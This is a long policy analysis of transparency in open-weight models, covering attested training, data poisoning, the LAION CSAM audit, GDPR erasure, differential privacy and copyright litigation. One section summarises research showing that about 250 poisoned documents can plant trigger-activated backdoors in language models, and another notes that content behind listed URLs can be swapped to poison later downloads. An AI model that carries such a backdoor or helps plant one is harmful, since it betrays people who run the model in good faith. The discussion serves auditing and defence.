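Attested training shifts trust to the chip maker. The developer trains inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware measures the code it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer certifies. The code adds hashes of the training data and the resulting weights. A user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the published files. *Laminator* (2024) is an early system of this kind.

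The public can make all of these comparisons only if the developer has published the data, code and weights, which is why Zingg and colleagues call attested training a benefit specific to fully open models. Users must also trust that nobody with physical access to the machine has found a way into the protected area.

Size is the other limit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to train today's large models inside such an environment, and proposes recomputing samples of a fine-tuning run there instead. This limit may not last, because NVIDIA's secure mode now encrypts the links between several chips in a machine and can attest to the whole arrangement, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But frontier training uses many thousands of chips, far more than that arrangement covers.

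### 250 documents among billions

Proof that a model was trained on a published corpus doesn't show that the corpus is harmless. Somebody may have added data that gives the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests miss it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights, with 100,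 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each corpus. The backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish, didn't work with 100 documents. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The result depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

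Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to uncover poisoned documents. The OLMo corpus behind Ai2's tracing tool had 3.2 billion documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, a person who read a million documents at random, which would take roughly eight years of full-time work at a document a minute, would have about an 8% chance of seeing at least one. Software can search the whole corpus, but someone has to tell it what to look for. Although gibberish would be fairly easy to spot, Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which the poisoned text never states the behaviour it teaches, or hides it in encrypted form. Finding the documents wouldn't settle who was to blame, because an outsider could have posted them on a website that the developer later crawled.

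The implications for the largest models are less clear. The experiments stopped at 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents would be enough in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is also a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can fine-tune it without a backdoor, so poisoning mainly adds a different risk, which is harm to people who run the model in good faith.

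In the replay example, one tampered step would probably escape an auditor. But Souly and colleagues found that poisoned documents were less effective when many were packed into each step, perhaps because a model needs several separate steps to learn the behaviour. An attacker who uses only a few steps to avoid detection may therefore need more poisoned documents.

### What outsiders have found in open data

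*Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, takes the opposite view from Zingg and colleagues. It attacks a draft definition of open-source AI that didn't require the training data. It argues that without the data, nobody can be confident in a model from a hobbyist or other little-known developer, who lacks the reputation that lets businesses trust Meta or Mistral. The post is right that hiding the data rules out one kind of check. But the poisoning results weaken its argument because they suggest that reading the data isn't enough to establish confidence, although inspection has turned up serious problems.

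The best-known case involves LAION-5B, a dataset from the non-profit LAION. It contained 5.86 billion pairs of image links and captions, taken from web pages archived by Common Crawl. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), Stability AI used a subset to train the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse material. He had compared the entries with hashes of known illegal images, including perceptual hashes, which catch altered copies because they stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes many hundreds of known images, along with new candidates that outside parties then verified. 404 Media reported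 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008.

That is about one entry in 1.8 million. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group still thought the images were probably affecting what AI tools could generate and adding to the abuse of real victims who appeared several times. LAION (2023) replied that its datasets held only links to the public web, not images, and that it had developed and published its own filters. It took the datasets down while it checked them.

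LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, after working on it with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group (LAION, 2024). They matched the entries against more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and links, without opening the material, and removed 2,236 links. About 5.5 billion pairs remained, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

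Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's work but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn too. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, remained easy to download until the company Runway removed it that same week.

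An outsider probably could not have made this discovery if LAION had kept its list secret. Thiel also had hashes of known images that child-protection organisations had spent years compiling, whereas someone looking for backdoors has no comparable resource.

The correction has since spread to other datasets. *MONET* (2026), an open image collection, kept entries from one part of LAION only if they also appeared in the safer edition of Re-LAION. This removed 1.29 million images, far more than the number of illegal links, because the safer edition applies a broader standard. Further filters then removed another 1.19 million.

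Newer audits cover other problems. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined personal information in a large web-scraped dataset. *The Algorithmic Gaze* studied the program LAION used to score how attractive images were. The scores helped determine which images Stable Diffusion was trained on. Companies have also used this open program to select images for their private datasets, so studying it gives outsiders some information about data they can't see.

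Open models also help researchers study attacks. Souly and colleagues were able to resume training EleutherAI's Pythia from a saved midpoint for their language-switching experiment because EleutherAI had published the code, the intermediate weights and the state of the training software.

### Corpora that exist only as web addresses

LAION published links partly because it didn't want to host the images. A list of links is also much smaller than the data, and it avoids redistributing other people's work. But the developer doesn't control the content at those links.

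Pages disappear, and owners withdraw consent or change the licence, as happened with a collection of Finnish news texts that Zingg and colleagues mention. The content at an address can also change without any visible sign, so an auditor might find a harmless page where the developer had collected a dangerous one, or the reverse. Attackers can exploit this by replacing the content at an address on a published list, so that the next developer to download the dataset gets poisoned data.

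Even gradual changes to the training text would prevent an exact replay. Each main step of the Open-1B run used 1,152 sequences of text. If only 1% of the sequences had changed since training, the chance that all the sequences in a given step were unchanged would be 0.99¹¹⁵², or about 1 in 100,000. Gensyn avoided this problem by publishing the text itself.

A developer that can't republish its data could list a hash of each page's text beside its address. An auditor could then tell which pages had changed, and a later developer could reject them. The hashes wouldn't recover the original text, so auditors could read it only if the original developer or a trusted archive had kept a private copy for them.

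### What an outsider can check today

| Claim about an open-weight model | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| This file is the one the developer released | Yes, by comparing its hash with the developer's |
| The model gets this score on this test | Yes, by running the test |
| The published corpus contains this document | Yes, by searching the text, but less reliably with a list of addresses |
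| The developer trained on this document | Sometimes, if the model has memorised it |
| These weights came from this corpus | Only for a few models built for the purpose, such as Open-1B |
| The developer used no other data | Generally no, though one counterexample can disprove it |
| The corpus contains no backdoor | No |

An analyst estimating misuse risk can often avoid relying on claims that can't be checked. If a developer says it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, the analyst can test a fine-tuned copy of the model, and the results are just as informative if the developer lied. Trust matters more when the analyst needs to know that something was absent from the corpus, such as the questions on a public benchmark.

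Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that openness might discourage dishonesty by making developers more likely to get caught, but they doubt it has much effect when detection is this weak. The likelihood of getting caught depends heavily on what the developer leaves out. If a developer omits a novel that the model recites at length, anyone with the weights can expose the omission, but a developer that omits virology papers the model saw only once has almost no chance of being caught.

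## Personal data in open corpora and open weights

People who want to know whether their old forum posts were used to train a model have much the same problem as an auditor checking whether virology papers were left out. The model probably can't recite a post that appeared only once in its training data, so they can find out only if the developer discloses something about that data. But if the developer publishes the whole corpus, everyone who downloads it also gets the posts.

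### Three ways to expose a person

Suppose a woman gave her real name and phone number in a health forum post and mentioned that she has epilepsy. A developer's crawler collected the post, and the developer has released a model trained on it.

If the developer also published the corpus, anyone can search it for her name. This adds little risk if the post is still online, where a search engine may find it anyway, but much more if she has since deleted the post, because the corpus still contains it.

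The weights may also reproduce her phone number when someone prompts the model with the start of the post. That is more likely if other sites copied the post.

Finally, the model may infer things about her that no document in the corpus contains. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models can often work out where people live from their Reddit comments. The model needs only general knowledge and her comments in the prompt, so deleting her post from the corpus wouldn't prevent this. Inferences can also be wrong, and a false claim about her health could do as much damage as a true one.

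| Exposure | Closed service | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the corpus | The developer holds the only copy and can delete from it | The same if the corpus stays secret; if not, copies spread beyond the developer's control |
| Text that the weights reproduce | The provider can filter answers or replace the model | Users can run the model without a filter and keep the old version |
| Inferences about people | The provider can refuse requests and may notice someone profiling thousands of people | The developer can do neither on someone else's machine |

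For most people whose personal data is in a web corpus, publishing the text exposes far more of that data than publishing the weights does. Releasing the weights matters most for people whose details appear on many pages.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, so it clearly covers a corpus with names in it. Whether it also covers a file of weights is disputed, and the answer determines whether people have any rights over the model itself.

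In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, said when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For every person in the data, there must be only an insignificant probability that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it from the model's answers, even by accident. Authorities have to decide case by case, considering every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

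This test will be harder for open-weight models to pass. The EDPB expects authorities to vary the testing between a publicly available model, which an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods, and an internal one that only employees can use. It also notes that measures applied to outputs may be ineffective against extraction by someone with direct access to the model. An output filter might therefore help a closed model qualify as anonymous, but it wouldn't help much once the weights were public.

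Low average memorisation is also weak evidence that a model is anonymous, because the test applies to each person. The EDPB suggests that developers document the ratio of training data to weights, which for a large model implies very little memorisation on average. But a crime victim whose address appeared on thousands of pages might be identifiable from the model even if almost nobody else is.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection had reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. Its example is the name "Mia Müller", which a model breaks into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training records how often such fragments follow one another in different contexts, and neither the fragments nor these relationships refer to a particular woman. On this view, keeping a model on a server isn't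 processing personal data, people can demand correction or erasure only of inputs and outputs, and unlawful training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

The argument about fragments is hard to reconcile with the extraction experiments. Llama 3.1 70B also works with fragments, yet it reproduced almost an entire novel from a six-token prompt. If the relationships between fragments can store that much text, they can also store personal data such as an address.

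Hamburg's second argument relies on EU case law, which disregards ways of identifying people that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection thinks extraction attacks may be both. An attacker needs expertise, may have to break through technical protections, and can't tell a memorised fact from an invented one without the training data, which is rarely public. This reasonably describes an attack on a closed service, but someone attacking an open-weight, open-data model has no access controls to break and can check a suspected fact by searching the corpus. Publishing the corpus therefore weakens the case that the weights are anonymous.

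The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between the two, arguing that the answer depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that brings out the data. This fits the evidence better than one rule for all models, but a developer who publishes weights can't know which prompts people will use.

### Training without consent

Developers can't ask everyone on the web for consent, so most rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis with three conditions. They must have a lawful and specific interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted this basis in interim proceedings when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts.

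Safeguards can allow a developer to meet the third condition. The EDPB lists many, including leaving out sites that object to scraping, keeping an opt-out list, and waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object. It also lists extra transparency, such as details of the collection criteria and of all the datasets used. Developers can provide this transparency by naming datasets without publishing their contents.

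If a model was trained unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer or order it to erase some or all of the dataset, or even the model. Companies that use someone else's model also have to make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully, for example by looking at the source of the data. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* says that such a check would take considerable effort. If an open-weight model comes with no data disclosure, it's hard to see how a small company could do the check.

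In July 2026, the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation that treat anonymity as relative, following a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. As Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains, the same dataset can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. This could help a developer that shares a dataset with a few partners who can't identify anyone in it. It helps much less with a public download, since some downloaders may well be able to identify someone.

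The other draft covers web scraping for generative AI and applies to people who reuse scraped datasets as well as those who scrape the data, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). Anyone in the EU who trains on a published corpus therefore has their own duties. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that incidentally collecting sensitive data, such as health information, isn't unlawful if the developer takes measures to prevent its dissemination. Publishing a corpus disseminates the data in it, so a developer appears to need to clean a corpus much more thoroughly before publishing it than if it kept the corpus secret.

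#### The Digital Omnibus proposal on data

The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act is already in force, but the part that would amend the GDPR is not. In April 2026, member states rejected an article in the GDPR part that would have named legitimate interest as a basis for AI training (Agence Europe, 2026). But on 21 October, they agreed on a negotiating position that includes such an article, now numbered 88bis. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and negotiations can start only after that.

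Under the member states' text, people would keep the right to object, and a corpus could contain sensitive data only as an incidental residue. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that a company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that isn't technically possible, stop it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. A closed provider could use the second option by adding a filter. The developer of an open-weight model probably couldn't, because publishing the weights sends whatever they contain to third parties.

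In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the plan "digital expropriation", and his organisation argues that the promised safeguards only repeat existing duties. That criticism seems fair for the right to object, which already applies whenever a developer relies on legitimate interest, but the rule on sensitive data has more substance.

### One erasure request

The woman from the health forum finds her post in the published corpus of an open-weight model and asks the developer to erase it. We assume that she is entitled to have it erased.

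The developer first has to find every copy. A search for her phone number finds exact copies of the post but misses a reply that mentions only her first name and her illness. A search for her name may return other people, and the developer may need to ask her for more personal data to rule them out.

Deleting a post from the hosted corpus is easy. The GDPR also requires a developer that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who hold it about a deletion request. A public list of the deleted posts would lead curious people to them, since older copies of the corpus still circulate. The developer could instead publish a hash of each whole post. This is much safer than publishing a hash of a phone number alone, which offers little protection because a computer can quickly hash every possible number and look for a match.

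Erasure also conflicts with the methods for proving where weights came from. Once a post is deleted from the training data, nobody can exactly replay the training steps that used it. The developer could keep a sealed copy for auditors, but then it hasn't really erased the post.

Next, the developer can test the current weights by giving the model the text before the woman's phone number and calculating the probability that it produces the right digits. If seven digits are unknown, a blind guess succeeds once in 10 million tries, so a probability near that suggests there is little to remove. A probability of 1% would mean the model has memorised the number. A closed provider could then block the number the same day, while the developer of an open-weight model would probably have to retrain it and persuade people to switch. Releasing a corrected version also creates a new risk, because someone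 with both versions can compare their answers and look for the person whose details disappeared.

An authority is unlikely to order retraining over one post. The EDPB tells authorities to weigh the risk to people, the amount of data and the technical and financial feasibility of a remedy.

The developer's best chance to honour the request in full is when it trains the next version. It can leave the post out of the training data and add the post's hash to a block list, so that a new crawl doesn't bring it back. This works if the developer trains from scratch. If it continues training from the current weights, as Singapore's SEA-LION team did with other companies' models, traces of the post may carry over.

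The developer can't change or delete copies of the corpus or the weights that people have already downloaded. Each company that runs the model is responsible for its own use of it, so the woman could write to those companies too, but she has no way of knowing which they are.

### Protections during training

Since erasure works so poorly after release, most of the protection has to come earlier.

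Removing duplicates is the easiest way to reduce memorisation. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. But ordinary deduplication removes only repeated text, and so misses personal facts that recur in different words, as they often do. For example, a model can learn a defendant's name from fifty news stories about the same court case, even if no two stories share a sentence.

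Developers can also remove identifiers. Software easily recognises email addresses, bank account numbers and other strings with a fixed format, and the EDPB suggests replacing names and addresses with fake ones. Unlike the other measures, removing identifiers protects people in the published corpus as well as in the weights. It does much less for a sentence like "the only vet in our village has epilepsy", which identifies someone without a name or number. Errors also add up in a large corpus. The 2025 audit *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* found passports, credit cards, CVs and many recognisable faces in a public image dataset, even though its curators had run face-blurring software.

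#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these measures with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. Take two corpora, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one record, and let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models:

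*P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ*

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. If δ is negligible and someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the corpus, studying the weights can raise that to at most 73% when ε is 1, 88% when ε is 2, and 99.97% when ε is 8.

In differentially private training, the developer caps how much each record can change the weights at each step and then adds random noise. This limits how much anyone can learn from the weights about whether a particular record was in the training data. The guarantee suits open weights unusually well because it covers anything anyone later does with the weights alone, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

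The main drawback is lower quality, because the noise also obscures rare facts the model should learn. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained with ε of at most 2, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The EDPB recommends that authorities look for techniques like differential privacy but doesn't give a value for ε, so a developer could truthfully claim to use differential privacy while setting ε so high that it protects almost nobody.

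The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. If someone's phone number appears in ten sequences, the effective ε for that number is ten times as high. At an ε of 20, the factor *e^ε* is about 485 million.

#### Training a model to forget the exact words

Other methods change the training objective, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In 2024, Hans and colleagues proposed the "goldfish loss", which leaves a small share of tokens out of the error calculation. The words just before a token determine whether it is skipped, so the same tokens are skipped in every identical copy of a passage. The model never learns those tokens and has to guess them when reproducing the passage. In one test, a Llama model trained 100 times on 100 Wikipedia articles memorised 84 of them word for word with the ordinary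 objective and none with the goldfish loss.

The method works better for long passages than for personal details. If it skips one token in fifty, a 500-token passage has about ten skipped tokens, and a model that predicts each one correctly half the time would reproduce the whole passage about once in a thousand tries. A phone number might take only four tokens, so there is a 92% chance (0.98⁴) that none of them is skipped.

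### How Apertus handled personal data

Apertus, the Swiss open-weight and open-data model, combined four of these measures, according to the technical report and model card for its first version, released in 2025.

The team honoured opt-outs retroactively. It checked websites' robots.txt files, which tell crawlers to stay away, as of January 2025. It then removed blocked sites even from crawls made years earlier, before those sites had opted out. The team also replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders, and trained with the goldfish loss.

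Under the fourth measure, the developers accept deletion requests after release and offer a file of hashes that people running Apertus can use to filter its output. They strongly advise users to download the latest file every six months.

This goes further than most developers of open models, and the retroactive opt-out is the most useful part because it takes effect before anyone has a copy. But the opt-out gives the choice to website owners. If the health forum never blocked crawlers, its members' posts could stay in, whatever the members wanted. The output filter depends entirely on the goodwill of whoever runs the model, as Zingg and colleagues point out for local copies in general. A small change in spelling could also get past the filter if it uses ordinary hashes.

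### Search tools and restricted access

A developer could offer a search tool that lets people check for their own data, without publishing the corpus. The EU's public summary doesn't allow this check, because it might list a health forum but wouldn't show whether a particular post was included. If the tool displayed the matching documents, as Ai2's does, a stalker could search an unpublished corpus for someone else's name and read the results.

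A safer tool would accept only a long exact phrase, such as a full sentence from the post, and answer yes or no. Someone who can type the sentence already has it, so the answer reveals only whether the developer used it. This approach fails when people have forgotten what they wrote or have never seen what others wrote about them. Searching by name would find more, but the developer would have to verify who was asking by collecting identity documents from people worried about their privacy.

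Under restricted access, researchers must apply for the corpus and sign an agreement, so the developer knows who has copies and can pass on erasure requests. But the developer also chooses who may inspect its data, and people whose data is in the corpus still can't check it themselves.

For scraped text full of personal details, offering exact-phrase search and restricted access seems better than publishing everything or disclosing nothing. Full publication remains reasonable for legislation, encyclopedias and old books, which put fewer private people at risk. Neither search nor restricted access helps someone whose details the released weights have memorised, and people would have to trust that the search covers everything the developer used.

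Developers currently have little reason to build such a search tool. Zingg and colleagues note that anyone can search an open corpus for sensitive data, but that it is harder to prove a closed-data model was trained on such data. A search tool would give people the evidence they need for a complaint, so a developer that offers one takes on legal risk that a competitor that discloses nothing avoids.

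## Copyright claims and trade secrets

People whose forum posts are in a training corpus can ask the developer to erase them, and a novelist whose book is in the corpus can also sue for money. Under US copyright law, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work that a company infringes, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 200,000 books, damages could range from $150 million to $30 billion. Naming a single dataset in its documentation can expose a developer to this risk. Many companies also argue that describing their data would give valuable secrets to competitors.

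### From Books3 to *Kadrey v. Meta*

In October 2020, the programmer Shawn Presser announced Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Cooper and colleagues later used in their extraction tests. The books came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. EleutherAI included Books3 in the Pile, a public training dataset. In its paper on the Pile, EleutherAI disclosed the source of the books and gave the size of Books3 as 108 gigabytes, about 12% of the dataset, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI* (2024).

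*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), Meta's February 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model, included a table of data sources and each one's share of the training. Books made up 4.5%. The paper named two book collections: Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright, and the Books3 section of the Pile.

The writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden filed their *Complaint* (2023) against Meta on 7 July 2023. They could trace the training data to Bibliotik through Meta's paper and then EleutherAI's, so they didn't have to extract any text from the model.

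Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed most of their claims that November, as Skadden's *Court Grants Motion To Dismiss in Kadrey AI Training Data Case* (2023) reports. The claim that Meta had illegally copied the books for training remained, so the case went into discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. By January 2025, the *Third Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2025) had extended the allegations beyond Books3 to other "shadow libraries", or online collections of pirated books. It alleged that Meta had compared pirated files from one of these, LibGen, with books available for licence, to help decide whether to pursue a licence.

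Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim in June 2025, but the case continues. The authors also accuse Meta of distributing their books, because torrent software usually uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it. The court will hear arguments on that claim on 25 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026).

### What the lawsuits have done to disclosure

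Meta released Llama 2 eleven days after the authors sued. The Llama 2 paper described the pretraining data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, and Meta published no comparable table of sources for Llama 3 or Llama 4. The lawsuit can't fully explain the change, since Meta must have nearly finished the paper by then, but it gave the company a good reason not to resume listing its sources. Books3 became harder to get in August 2023, when a site that hosted it removed it after a complaint from the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance.

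Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, wrote in June 2025 that copyright lawsuits had hardly changed which data companies train on but had made them much less open about it. She added that researchers at some companies had cited lawsuits as the reason they couldn't release their work on data. EleutherAI published the Pile, so it has an interest in the matter, but her account is more direct evidence than the timing of Meta's papers, and it fits what Wan and colleagues suspected.

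Lawsuits aren't the only reason developers withhold details of their training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, gave no details of how the company built its dataset. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and authors sued the company later.

Developers that don't disclose their training data may still have to reveal it in a lawsuit. In September 2026, a federal judge doubted that Meta had identified every magazine it used for training, after it listed only nine issues from a 17-year period, saying that this "seems rather fanciful to me" (Law360, *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). But plaintiffs need a plausible case before they can demand such a list, and that case is harder to build when the developer has disclosed nothing. Courts also often restrict who may see the training data a company hands over, so a lawsuit can produce a far better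 account of a corpus than any public summary without risk analysts ever seeing it.

An open-weight developer gains less than a closed one from not disclosing its training data, because authors can easily test the weights for memorised text from their books. This test is much more useful to J. K. Rowling than to most writers. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised very little of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, so without Meta's documentation he would have found it much harder to show that Meta had used the book.

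### Fair use in late 2026

Fair use is a US defence for some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Two judges in the same California district applied these factors to language models in June 2025, two days apart.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 482,000 books. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

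Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but with much greater reservations. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), he wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. A model trained on biographies, for example, could produce enough new ones to reduce sales of lesser-known biographies written by people. He rejected Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in very little time. Meta won because the plaintiffs had presented no evidence of this effect, known as market dilution. The ruling covers only the thirteen authors then in the case.

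The two judges also differed on piracy. Chhabria treated Meta's downloading from shadow libraries as part of a fair use, and the authors suing Meta asked in June 2026 for an immediate appeal to resolve the conflict, as MLex's *Authors seek to appeal US ruling* (2026) reports. On 8 July, Chhabria decided to wait until the question could be appealed together with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

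On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to use case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, so their ruling doesn't settle whether companies may train language models on copyrighted books.

Revealing where a developer got its books may be riskier than revealing that it trained on them. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company could disclose fairly safely that it had bought and scanned its books, but could owe thousands of dollars per title if it had downloaded them from LibGen. The EU and Californian disclosure rules also focus more on the source of training data than on anything else.

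Publishing the corpus is even riskier, because a public download containing the full text of books is clearly a substitute for them. A judge who accepts training as fair use does so partly because the model isn't such a substitute, so a developer could win on training and still have no defence for posting its corpus.

### Whether the weights are a copy

If a model's weights count as a copy of the books they have memorised, a developer that releases the weights is also distributing those books, even if it keeps its training corpus secret. Two European courts considered whether weights count as a copy in November 2025, within a week of each other, and appear to have reached opposite answers.

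The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, the open-weight image generator. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that any of it took place in the UK. It argued instead that the weights were an "infringing copy", which UK law bans people from knowingly importing or distributing. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one, because they did not store any of Getty's pictures and never had.

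GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models stored no particular texts, only what they had learned from the whole dataset, and that users were responsible for what they asked for. The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It held that the lyrics were reproducibly fixed in the weights, that this was a copy even though the weights held only numbers, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining didn't cover it.

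| | *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | *GEMA v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 November 2025 | 11 November 2025 |
| Model | Stable Diffusion, open weights | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, closed |
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine songs |
| Finding | The weights store none of the pictures | The weights contain the lyrics |
| If applied to a release of weights | Distributing them isn't distribution of copies | Every upload and download copies the memorised works |

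The judgments conflict less than the table suggests, because the courts had different evidence about different models. Famous song lyrics are very likely to be memorised because they appear on thousands of websites, but a typical stock photograph is not. By the London judge's reasoning, a language model that had stored most of a novel might be an infringing copy. The finding that Stable Diffusion's weights store no pictures is right for almost all of its training images, but not for every one. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tried to extract 350,000 of the most duplicated images and recovered about a hundred near-copies.

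Neither judgment was final. The Munich ruling was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to take the infringing-copy question to the Court of Appeal.

American courts have only partly settled whether a model is itself a derivative work or a copy of the books it was trained on. Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* describes the plaintiffs' claim that LLaMA was a "derivative work" of their books, as a translation or film version would be. Chhabria dismissed that claim in 2023 and called it nonsensical. That seems right for a model as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether a model contains copies of particular books. US law defines a copy as an object from which a work can be reproduced "with the aid of a machine", and Llama 3.1 70B fits that definition rather well for *Harry Potter*. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that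 a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it in this sense. Fair use could still excuse the copy. In his 2025 ruling, Chhabria found that Llama could not produce enough of the thirteen plaintiffs' text to matter, though he might have found otherwise if Rowling had been a plaintiff.

If the Munich view prevails, open-weight developers will face more legal risk than closed ones. OpenAI can filter out the lyrics or replace the model, but an open-weight developer can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. Hosts such as Hugging Face could also be liable. Before release, a developer would have to test whether the model reproduces text from a long list of popular works, and retrain it if it reproduces too much.

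Delaying the release of models that can recite copyrighted text would do little to reduce misuse, because how much of *Harry Potter* a model can recite is unrelated to how well it can answer questions about virology. Copyright law could therefore delay a harmless release without delaying a hazardous one.

### What competitors could learn

Information is a trade secret in California if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources of the company's data, the amount of data, and the company's methods for cleaning it all qualify.

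Its example of a valuable source is legal text. Many developers would think of collecting judgments from court websites, but fewer might think of the legal site Justia or the US Government Publishing Office. If xAI revealed that it used such a site, competitors could collect the same pages. The example isn't very convincing, since any competitor that employs a lawyer could think of Justia. The argument is stronger for public sources that are obscure. If xAI had an exclusive licence for an archive, competitors would learn that the archive exists but still couldn't use it.

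xAI also claims secrecy for the way it balances public with private data, and text with images and sound. Finding a good mixture takes many experiments. With only five sources and shares in steps of 10%, there are 1,001 possible mixtures, and real corpora have many more sources. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of what a good mixture is worth. The researchers used a small model to choose new proportions for the Pile, then trained a model with 8 billion weights on the result. It reached the accuracy of a model trained on the original proportions in 2.6 times fewer steps. A competitor that has already tuned its own mixture would gain much less than that, but even a few per cent of a frontier training run is a lot of money.

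Trade-secret arguments against disclosing training data are weaker for open-weight models, because competitors can build on the released model and recover some of its post-training data. Under California's trade-secret law, reverse engineering alone isn't an improper way to learn a secret, so a developer that publishes its weights has little protection for what others can work out from them, unless its licence forbids reverse engineering. But the exact pretraining mixture stays secret, and competitors could use it for their next models if the developer disclosed it.

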